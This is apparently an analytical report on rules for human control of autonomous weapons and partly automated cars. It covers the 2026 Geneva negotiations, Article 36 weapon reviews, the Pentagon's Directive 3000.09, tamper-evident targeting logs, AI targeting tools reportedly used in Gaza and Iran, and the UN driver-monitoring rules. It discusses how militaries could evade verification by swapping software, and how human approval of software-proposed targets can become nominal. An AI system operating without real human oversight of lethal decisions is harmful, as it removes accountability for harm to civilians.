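The December draft would have prevented a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the conditions people set before launch, such as the valley, the 30 minutes and the profile of a launcher.

The munition has clearly changed its target if it starts to treat any vehicle under a camouflage net as a launcher, whereas a gust that blows it 20 metres outside the box makes no significant change. It is harder to judge a case in which a launcher drives out of the valley in the 29th minute and the munition follows it for another two kilometres. Whether that change is significant could depend on whether the next village is three kilometres away or thirty. During the September session, the Chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material"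 because he considered them unhelpfully vague, but "material" also requires judgement.

Türkiye said that the clause allowed autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had authorised beforehand. That seems sensible, since otherwise a munition would need permission to swerve away from gunfire, but it also leaves a way around the clause. A commander who authorises the munition at launch to "follow launchers wherever they go" has approved the longer chase in advance, so the munition changes nothing when it continues. The clause would have worked only alongside real limits on the initial orders.

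Türkiye was still explaining its reading of the clause on the afternoon of 4 September, so the clause seems to have been dropped in the last hours of the negotiation. A few days later, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters and reviews of modified weapons among the subjects missing from the report. The limits were the only measure in the list that dealt directly with machines that learn during use, the kind Matthias discussed when he began the debate on responsibility gaps.

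### Switching it off

The December draft asked for two very different safeguards, joined by "and/or": that people be able to deactivate a LAWS in a timely manner, and that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Suppose that in the 12th minute the munition starts to dive towards a white-covered truck. The dive takes 8 seconds, and an order to abort takes 2 seconds to arrive, so the commander has 6 seconds to notice the mistake, decide and press the button. Drivers have sometimes needed longer than that to take back control after a warning from their car, and the munition gives no warning of its mistake. If the enemy jams the radio link, the commander cannot abort the strike. The timer does not help either, because the munition hits the truck long before the 30 minutes are up.

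The munition's timer is enough for it to comply with the draft. The timer limits how long a lost weapon can remain a threat, and an inspector can test it with a stopwatch, but it doesn't let anyone stop a particular attack. The draft may have had to allow this, because a strict duty to allow recall would also cover many ordinary missiles, an objection Horowitz and Scharre made to the robot arms control experts in 2015. A narrower rule might require a working link whenever civilians are likely to be in the search area, and set the number of seconds within which an order to abort must take effect.

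### Duties that concern people

The December draft also says that states should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. States should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". In March, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the clauses on interfaces and training because it regards a user's working knowledge of a weapon as a key part of meaningful human control.

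These clauses come closest to the tracing condition, but they face the difficulties already shown in experiments on supervision. It is harder for an army to prove that the commander in the valley would doubt a high-confidence match on the screen than to prove that the commander attended a course. The phrase "as much as possible" also sets no rate of missed errors at which training has failed. Under the draft, states "must" hold individuals accountable "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", but the draft does not specify which officer is accountable if the munition hits a truck.

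Most delegations seemed to agree in substance on a clause about unlawful weapons, but it was dropped because no verb was acceptable to everyone. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

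### Who should decide what counts as control

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL, but holds that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and expects LAWS to reduce the harm that war does. Armies differ in their weapons, training and command structures, so a single method of control might suit some of them badly. But under Russia's approach, the state that used the weapon would also decide how much control is enough, and if every method is acceptable, other states cannot show that it chose badly.

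Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads every "must" in the report as restating a state's existing obligations, which differ between states. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It does not want the report to become the basis for a treaty. On Türkiye's reading, a commander who complied with IHL before September 2026 need not do anything differently afterwards. The report might still help a military lawyer interpret existing rules, though Türkiye resists even the suggestion that it reflects settled customary law.

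The United States opposes a binding treaty but is open to detailed work on the rules. During the final session it wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark whatever was not law. Afterwards it praised the paragraphs explaining control and human judgement as an important advance. It asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply to LAWS and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and it proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice. This could produce more precise guidance than a hurried treaty. But Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states whose insistence on changes weakened widely supported provisions. Guidance that no state has to follow would also leave a victim of the munition with nothing to invoke.

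Austria is among the states impatient for a binding protocol. It told the other states that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of drafting. It argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing unless the group had a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, but is open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

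Support for the treaty has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot pass anything, but it can make refusal more embarrassing. Supporters who give up on the CCW could also try to write a treaty elsewhere. South Africa supports negotiations but warned against moving them, because splitting the talks across several forums could deepen the divisions between states.

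### The prohibitions the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2021 that limits on use are not enough. It wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons outright: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It published a working paper on the elements of a binding treaty shortly before the September session (ICRC, 2026).

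The December draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit came close to the first prohibition, but the states removed it. The draft's remaining bans all repeat existing law. They cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, and attacks on civilians. The draft would allow a weapon that targets enemy soldiers by their body shape if its users could comply with IHL. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for states to return to a specific ban on such anti-personnel weapons.

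The second prohibition would be easier to apply than most of the measures on control. An investigator would check whether the weapon's target profiles include people, without having to decide how much judgement is appropriate. The prohibition would also prevent mistakes like one 한겨레21 describes, in which a system trained to recognise riflemen by their long, thin weapons attacks a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. Awkwardly, it would still allow the munition in the valley, which aims at a vehicle but kills the people inside. Opponents could also object that it bans a weapon that might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript does, which is the old disagreement between Arkin and Sharkey. That objection concerns whether the rule is wise, and the wording would still be clear enough to enforce.

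### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to make the next decision. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a promise to continue discussions and develop new rules within two years, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

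The states did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. The GGE will keep drafting until 2028, and the conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (UNODA, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). If the group continues to work by consensus, any state that opposes a binding treaty can stop the group from recommending one.

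## How a rule on human control of weapons could be checked

Even if the experts in Geneva agree by 2028 on what human control requires, someone would still have to check whether armies comply. The drafts so far leave that to each state. Most states already have a treaty duty to check their own new weapons, but few are known to do so.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a state that buys a drone abroad has to review it too.

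A legal review of a weapon can end in a ban or in conditions on use. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviewers who doubt that an AI-enabled weapon is predictable may have to restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings, or to use under direct human control at all times. A review can therefore impose human control on a particular weapon without a new treaty.

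The protocol does not specify how to carry out a review, as the ICRC points out in its guide. A state can set up a standing committee or appoint a single official. Buchan thinks that even a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser, though probably not one that uses complex AI. The reviewers have to be lawyers who understand test results, and good results can mislead them. A weapon might tell soldiers from civilians in every test without anyone knowing how, like the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures. A weapon that keeps learning after the review may also behave in ways that nobody tested.

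Of the 174 states that have ratified the protocol, only 15 to 20 are known to conduct their own reviews, according to the ICRC. The true number may be higher, because states tend to keep their reviews secret. Many other states rely on reviews by other states or on information from the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in the sale. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire. France has proposed that states exchange their procedures and agree on best practices. Other states would then learn how France reviews weapons in general, but not what it concluded about a particular weapon.

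The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but both conduct reviews anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that every state must review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to ensure respect for international humanitarian law.

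Even a careful review may miss how soldiers use the weapon. A "method of warfare" means a general way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of drones, and does not include a unit's tactics and procedures. Reviewers could approve the munition that searches for rocket launchers on condition that commanders use it only where there is little civilian traffic. But they will probably never examine the attack in the valley to see whether the commander checked the traffic on the road that morning.

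Software updates make it unclear when a weapon counts as new. Buchan thinks a state must repeat the review only after a material change. Under this test, a state would have to review cyber-defence software again after modifying it to pursue intruders into their own networks, but not a drone it had made lighter to save fuel. Australia's official guide goes further and extends reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole time in service. Buchan's test takes less work, but someone must judge whether each update is material, and that person usually works for the armed forces that want the update.

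### The Pentagon's procedure

The US Department of Defense has published its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to approve such a weapon twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
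| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, the training and the procedures allow it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

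The directive assigns responsibility for checking more clearly than any of the Geneva drafts do. It also asks for evidence that people can use the weapon properly, and requires the armed services to certify that operators have had the right training. But it sets no numerical thresholds. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or stop or ask for further instructions. The risk of hitting the wrong target must be at "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible level. This standard is looser than Simpson and Müller's, which requires the risk to be as low as technologically feasible. One under secretary is responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so numbers may exist elsewhere.

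Testing continues after the weapon's first operational tests. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If the weapon can enter a new operating state, the Pentagon's operational testing office can order further tests in that state. Senior officials must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. These checks require staff, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

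Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The munition would need the review if its makers intended it to attack any launcher it found, but not if they intended it to attack only launchers that an operator had selected.

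Even this distinction can become unclear during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now search for them one by one.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the department must now notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must identify the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though the department can put details in a classified annex.

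Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply the procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes reporters asking the department for months how it was carrying out the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

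The directive may also have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the first update since January 2023. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked him to explain by 26 June what safeguards it would contain (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to put the human role into law.

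The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and set up a database of failures and near misses. The advantage of a law is that the Pentagon could not change it alone. At present, the department writes the directive that requires the reviews, carries them out and decides when to waive them.

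### Why outsiders would struggle to verify control

Other states have even less information than Congress. Inspectors can count missiles or measure their size, but autonomy often depends on a setting. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track a target by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its software and orders, so an inspector who took one apart might not be able to tell how an army uses it.

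It is hard to establish after an attack whether a human controlled the weapon. In 2021, a United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A lost link also does little to prove that a drone chose its own target. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, its drones could continue without a radio signal, but operators had already selected the targets on their screens.

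If a treaty let inspectors watch a demonstration, an army could show them a drone that waits for human approval and load different software the next day. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with the software on drones in the field, but they would need access to those drones during a war. The approved software might also include both a mode that waits for approval and one that doesn't, so a matching fingerprint would not show which mode was used.

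Updates are also useful for safety. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A ban on updates would make inspection easier but leave known faults in place.

Inspecting a weapon's hardware can still disprove some claims of human control. If a munition has no radio receiver, nobody can call it off after launch. But finding a receiver would not show that anyone was monitoring the munition or had time to act.

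A company that supplies the software might notice a breach before any foreign inspector does. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. Trump's June order directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block an AI system the military depends on. There is a good argument for this, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle, but it would also leave a supplier who discovered a breach with little power to stop it.

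### Records that reveal tampering

If outsiders cannot watch the weapon, they might at least be able to inspect its records afterwards. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to record "target selection data and logic". This is close to the traceability that the states left out of their September report. But an army that has hit the wrong building has a motive to edit the record, so an outside investigator would want a way to detect changes.

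Cryptography offers one. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. If anyone alters the file, even by a single letter, the fingerprint changes. A log could work like this:

1. The system records each decision, with the time, the operator, the proposed target and the information on the screen.
2. It adds the fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it.
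3. Every night, the army sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body. This reveals practically nothing about the attacks.
4. After a disputed attack, the army hands over the log, and the outside body recalculates the fingerprints. If they do not match, someone has changed the log since that night.

The method lets an army commit itself to a record without publishing military secrets, but it only detects changes made after the army has sent the fingerprint. If an officer approves a target under a colleague's name, or a program presses the button automatically, the log will contain a false entry that the method can't detect. The army could also leave an attack out of the log. Investigators might discover this if they had other evidence of the attack, such as a crater and witnesses, and found no matching entry.

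A greater difficulty is that the fourth step depends on the army's cooperation. Nobody can reconstruct the log from its fingerprint, so if a state refuses to hand over the log, outsiders learn only that it refused. States that keep their legal reviews secret seem unlikely to show foreigners what their officers saw before an attack. A national court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance might have a better chance of seeing the log.

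An accurate log might show that a target appeared at 14:02:10 and that an officer approved it at 14:02:30. Twenty seconds might be enough if the officer had followed the target all morning, but far too little if the target was new to the officer. Even a record of the officer approving all 400 targets that week would not prove much, since all of the software's proposals may have been correct. To judge the quality of the approvals, investigators would also need to know how many of the proposals were wrong.

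### Approved targets in Gaza and Iran

The dispute about Israel's targeting in Gaza after October 2023 largely concerns the quality of such approvals. Buchan, drawing on reports by +972 Magazine, the Guardian and Human Rights Watch, describes three systems. Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In this account, human analysts examine the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, more senior intelligence officers make the final choice of targets, and others decide when and how to attack.

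That process appears to give humans a good deal of control, since several people stand between the software and the bomb. But unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had often spent only about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about what the software does and how carefully people check it, but both say that people approve the targets. Checking compliance with a rule that required only human approval would therefore not show which account is correct.

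Reports from the American war with Iran in 2026 leave similar questions open. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. These reports do not establish that AI selected the school, and a person relying on outdated information could have made the same mistake.

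A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't work out from that rate how long anyone spent on each target. If 50 officers had each checked 20 targets over 12 hours, they would have had 36 minutes for each. Five officers would have had less than four minutes. Planners may also have checked many targets before the war began. Even with 36 minutes, an officer could not have saved the school if every source they consulted repeated the old label. Under the tracking condition, the children's presence was a decisive reason not to attack, but nothing in the process responded to it.

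A defence official told NOTUS that the military always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. The official cited Directive 3000.09 in support, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version also provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention. The directive is therefore not evidence of the practice the official described, though the official may well be right about it.

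Neither case would clearly fall under the rules that states are discussing in Geneva. Those rules concern only autonomous weapons, and Lavender reportedly suggests targets to people, who then decide. Directive 3000.09 also covers only weapon systems. An army could therefore comply with a strict rule on autonomous weapons and still let software propose most of its targets.

Legal reviews might cover more. Buchan argues that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are "means of warfare" because they directly affect an army's ability to attack, and that Article 36 therefore requires states to review such tools. But the protocol does not bind Israel or the United States, and American lawyers review only weapons and weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. That could bring targeting tools under the directive,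 but a broad definition might also cover a weather service whose data feeds into the chain. Buchan's distinction would help, because he would review software that helps to pick targets but not software that only maps the terrain or helps a ship to navigate.

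## Road vehicles with a driver: timed and measured duties

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in Europe has to submit one for testing, whereas inspectors rarely get access to another country's weapons. Under this system, called type approval, an authority checks each vehicle design against technical regulations before anyone can buy it. Many of these regulations come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and countries outside Europe, such as Japan, apply them too. According to RDW, the Dutch approval authority, manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road.

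Two of the UN regulations cover cars that share the driving with a person, each at a different level on the scale of driving automation drawn up by SAE International, an engineers' association. Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible for driving. Level 3 systems do all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. Regulation 157 covers one kind of level 3 system, automated lane keeping on motorways.

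### Regulation 171: hands and eyes

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a level 2 car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver counts as disengaged after taking their hands off the wheel, or after turning their gaze or head away from everything relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant, though the dashboard never counts. Above 10 km/h, the original text sets these latest times for the car's response:

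| Latest time for each step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Alert to take control immediately | None specified | 5 seconds later |
| Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 10 seconds after the stronger request | 10 seconds after the stronger request |

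A car whose driver stops watching the road must therefore begin to stop within 18 seconds. At 130 km/h, it travels 181 metres before the first request is due and 650 metres before it must begin to stop. If the car has to begin such a stop more than once, it must block the system for the rest of the drive.

Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner, and there is a case for doing so. A 2006 study of everyday driving found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. A long glance may be less dangerous in a car that brakes by itself than in the ordinary driving studied, but five seconds is still a generous limit.

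A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would watch the road 4% of the time without ever reaching the limit. The drafters foresaw this and require manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, but don't say how many are too many.

Later amendments have shifted the driver's duty from holding the wheel towards watching the road. The 01 series of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 according to the United Nations (2025), allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car must still request hands on the wheel in certain conditions, and must stop if the driver ignores requests to watch the road, according to a summary by Japan's transport ministry, *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025). The 02 series, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted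 in June 2026, lets cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

### Regulation 157: a driver who may look away

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). While the system is on, it performs the driving task instead of the driver, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The driver may watch something on the car's screen where national law allows it, but must be available to take over.

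The car checks this by looking for signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. It must have detected at least two in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver. After 15 seconds without a suitable response, it must issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

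Once the car has issued a transition demand, the steps are as follows:

1. The car goes on driving and switches off anything unrelated to driving on its own screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the demand more insistent.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began, unless something has failed severely.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

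At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds if it keeps its speed, and another 163 metres while braking, so it stops a little over half a kilometre after the first request for the driver to take over. If the need for a handover is foreseeable, for instance because the motorway is about to end, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers need longer, and the manoeuvre exists for them. A driver who falls asleep might travel for 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop, or nearly 2 kilometres at top speed. That time consists of 30 seconds without signs of availability, 15 of warning and 10 of transition demand. Such a delay is still less worrying than 18 seconds of inattention in a level 2 car, because a level 3 car has to deal with the traffic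 by itself in the meantime.

Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was driving. It stores when the system was switched on or off, issued a transition demand, began an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, detected a collision or suffered a severe failure. It also stores the reason for a transition demand, such as an unavailable driver. This recorder differs from the event data recorder that new cars in the EU must carry, which saves measurements such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash.

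Suppose the log shows a transition demand at 14:10:00, the driver taking over at 14:10:07 and a collision at 14:10:08. The driver had been in control for only about a second when the car crashed, and the timestamps may be off by a second. Without the first two entries, an investigator might see only a human driver who hit something. The log makes it harder to turn the driver into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision in the time left.

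### Tracking and tracing under other names

Neither regulation uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Regulation 171 refers to a driver who is "engaged" and to actions that remain "controllable". Researchers make the connection, mainly the group at Delft. But many of the duties do serve one of the two conditions:

| Duty | What an inspector can check | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can override the steering (171) | The force needed is at most 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg | Tracking the driver's reasons |
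| The car lowers its set speed when it detects a lower limit (171) | The car's speed after the sign | Tracking the legislator's reasons |
| The car responds when the driver stops watching (171) | Seconds until each warning | Tracking, by keeping the driver part of the system |
| The driver is available, and gets time to take over (157) | Two signs in 30 seconds, then at least 10 seconds | Tracking, for the same reason |
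| The manufacturer explains the system's limits (171) | The manual, videos and website | Tracing, understanding the system |
| The car records who was driving (157) | The log | Tracing, as a record |

The interview study of Tesla drivers classified keeping hands on the wheel and staying alert as tracing. Both fit better under tracking, because a driver who looks down at a phone knows as much about the car as before, but the driver and car together stop responding to anything the car fails to detect. The same was true of the safety driver in Tempe.

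Regulation 171 also settles some conflicts about whose reasons take priority. The experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted an automated car to cross double yellow lines to pass a cyclist. Under the original text, a car may not propose a manoeuvre that would illegally cross a line, or change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. A driver who wants to pass the cyclist has to steer around by hand and is accountable for doing so.

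The regulation's tracing requirements are weaker for drivers than for manufacturers. It states that neither its provisions nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information they get, which resembles the lenient reading of the tracing condition. The manufacturer, however, must describe the conditions in which the system stops working properly, list those the system cannot detect, and justify to the authority why each of these gaps is safe. To do this, someone at the company has to put the facts together, which apparently nobody at Uber had done before the crash in Tempe.

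### What a stopwatch can settle

To test the limit for eyes off the road, an inspector can start a stopwatch when a driver looks at the centre screen. A car that shows its first request after 4.8 seconds passes, and one that takes 5.3 seconds fails. All five questions about an enforceable requirement have answers: the duty binds the manufacturer, it concerns the request, it is measured with a camera and a clock, the limit is 5 seconds, and the approval authority checks compliance. Two inspectors would rarely disagree about the result. None of the scores for human control that researchers have proposed can be checked nearly as reliably.

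Such precise rules could also change what happens on the road. Uber's safety driver looked down for 26.5 seconds earlier in her trip. A car that met Regulation 171 would have warned her after 5 seconds and begun to stop after 18 at the latest. The regulation would also have barred the manufacturer from letting the assistance system suppress the car's automatic emergency braking, as Uber suppressed the Volvo's.

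Only some of the duties are this firm. The introduction to Regulation 171 sorts its requirements by their verbs:

- The system "shall" do what the drafters expect in every relevant test.
- It "shall aim to" do what may not always be achievable.
- It "shall be designed to" do what inspectors can judge better from the design than from a test.

The deadlines for warnings fall in the first group, avoiding a detected collision in the second, and keeping the driver engaged, which is the purpose of the warnings, in the third. The regulation is stricter about the driver's hands and eyes than about the attention for which they are proxies. This is probably unavoidable, because otherwise a car would have to fail the test if it failed to keep one daydreaming driver engaged.

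It is also unclear whether anyone has shown that the limits are right. When a UN working party discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in the last, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair said the working party would welcome safety data. Norway's representative also worried that the new hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres bring level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

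### Eyes forward, mind elsewhere

Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot currently assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. Hands on the wheel had already proved a poor proxy for attention. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, reported on crashes of Teslas using Autopilot. According to Fortune (2022), in many cases drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires, but did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles ahead for an average of eight seconds.

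Cameras that track the driver's eyes are an improvement, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 show their limits. Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system for highways, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in all. Neither driver tried to brake. The NTSB discussed the crashes on 31 March 2026 and found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both.

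Particle.news' *NTSB Sets March 31 Hearing on Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* summarises what the investigators' files reveal about the monitoring:

- **San Antonio:** the system recorded the driver looking at the centre screen for most of the last five seconds. It issued two alerts to look ahead, and the driver did not brake.
- **Philadelphia:** the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road. A photo taken two seconds before the impact appears to show a phone in the driver's hand.

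In San Antonio the camera worked, but the warnings came too late or had no effect. A car could pass the eyes-off test in Regulation 171 without giving any warning in that situation, because the driver may have looked away for less than five seconds. In Philadelphia, if the files are right, the proxy itself failed. The driver was also drunk, which doesn't stop a person from facing forward, and the NTSB cites alcohol impairment in the probable cause.

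According to the trade outlet CBT News, the NTSB concluded that Ford's monitoring does not deal effectively with distraction, and that the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using the system. It recommended better monitoring, federal performance standards and mandatory recording of crash data. Recording would be particularly helpful for level 2 cars, because investigators need to know whether the assistance was on and what the monitor had registered.

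The two crashes show that a system can work as its makers intended while nobody in the car is watching the road. They are not enough to estimate how often monitoring fails, because nobody investigates the drives on which a warning made the driver look up in time.

### Tesla's system in Europe

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system that also works in cities. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, and the car monitors their eyes and checks that their hands are free. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the approval was provisional and used an EU procedure for new technologies. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objected that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series of Regulation 171.

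RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports over 1,000 RDW test runs and the use of data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available, "without any relevant incidents". RDW concludes that strict driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

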